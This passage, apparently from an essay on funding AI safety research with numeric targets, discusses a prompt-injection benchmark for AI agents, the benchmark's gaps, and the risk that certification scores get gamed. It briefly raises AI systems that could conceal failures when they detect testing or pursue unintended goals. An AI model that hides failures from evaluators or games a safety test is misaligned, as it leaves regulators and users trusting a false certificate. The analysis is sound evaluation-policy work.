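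The reserve could pay for agents whose design prevents them from acting on untrusted text. Early versions would probably complete too few tasks to meet the floor, so a team working only towards the target would avoid them. At Myers's price for a 30 percent change, $20 million would redirect only five established scientists. The funder would do better to look for people who already work on such designs, or for students who have not yet specialised.

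The review panel would follow written conditions. It would make the public test harder if agents did more than five percentage points worse on the secret attacks than on the public ones. It would replace the tasks if companies began selling a kind of agent the test did not cover. The attack team would also test agents from outside the programme. If those agents had improved as much as the programme's own, the panel would drop the target, unless it found that their developers had used the programme's results.

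The new version still has gaps. It counts a stolen password and a deleted calendar entry equally, as one successful attack each. It also measures single attempts, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at a 1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The attack team can only try what it can think of, and criminals may have more time and money. The floor allows agents to lose 20 ordinary tasks, which could all be in the area where users need agents most. An agent that resists every outside attack may still pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

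### Whether AI safety should have numeric missions

People who want numeric missions in AI safety argue that without measurement, researchers cannot tell progress from activity. Papers, grants and new teams multiply in any field that gets more money, whether or not anyone solves its problems. Without shared tests, for instance, the TrojAI teams might have reported success with detectors that worked mainly on the round they were built for.

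Opponents reply that nobody can yet measure alignment directly, as Bowkis and colleagues argued about automated research. One difficulty is that a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that failures happen less than once in a million uses. The model would also have to be unable to distinguish the trials from real use.

The goal may also be unclear. Some people in AI safety mainly want to prevent misuse by criminals, while others worry about systems that escape human control. Manheim says a metric chosen to hide incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

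The opponents most fear that a premature target would lead to unsafe systems being certified. In another invented example, 20 of 100 AI systems are unsafe, and a test passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. Of the 82 systems that pass, 6 are unsafe, or 7 percent. The test then becomes a target, and developers adjust their systems until 80 percent of the unsafe ones pass. Now 16 of the 92 systems that pass are unsafe, or 17 percent. The certificate adds little information beyond the original rate of 20 percent, but customers and regulators may still trust it.

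Supporters of a target score are right when testers can safely produce the failure many times, an independent team can keep inventing new tests, and people can correct a mistake they discover later. Attacks on today's agents largely meet these conditions. The opponents' objections hold for failures that are very rare, that would appear only once a system had real power, or that a system could conceal if it knew it was being tested. Funders can evaluate research on these failures without a target score, just as the Air Force's evaluators ranked open proposals without one.

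The harm a number can do also depends on who uses it. A funder that chooses the wrong research target may waste $100 million, but if a developer treats the same score as permission to release a system, the harm may be irreversible. A funder can require its grantees to publish a list of untested dangers next to every score, but it cannot stop an AI company from quoting the score without the list.
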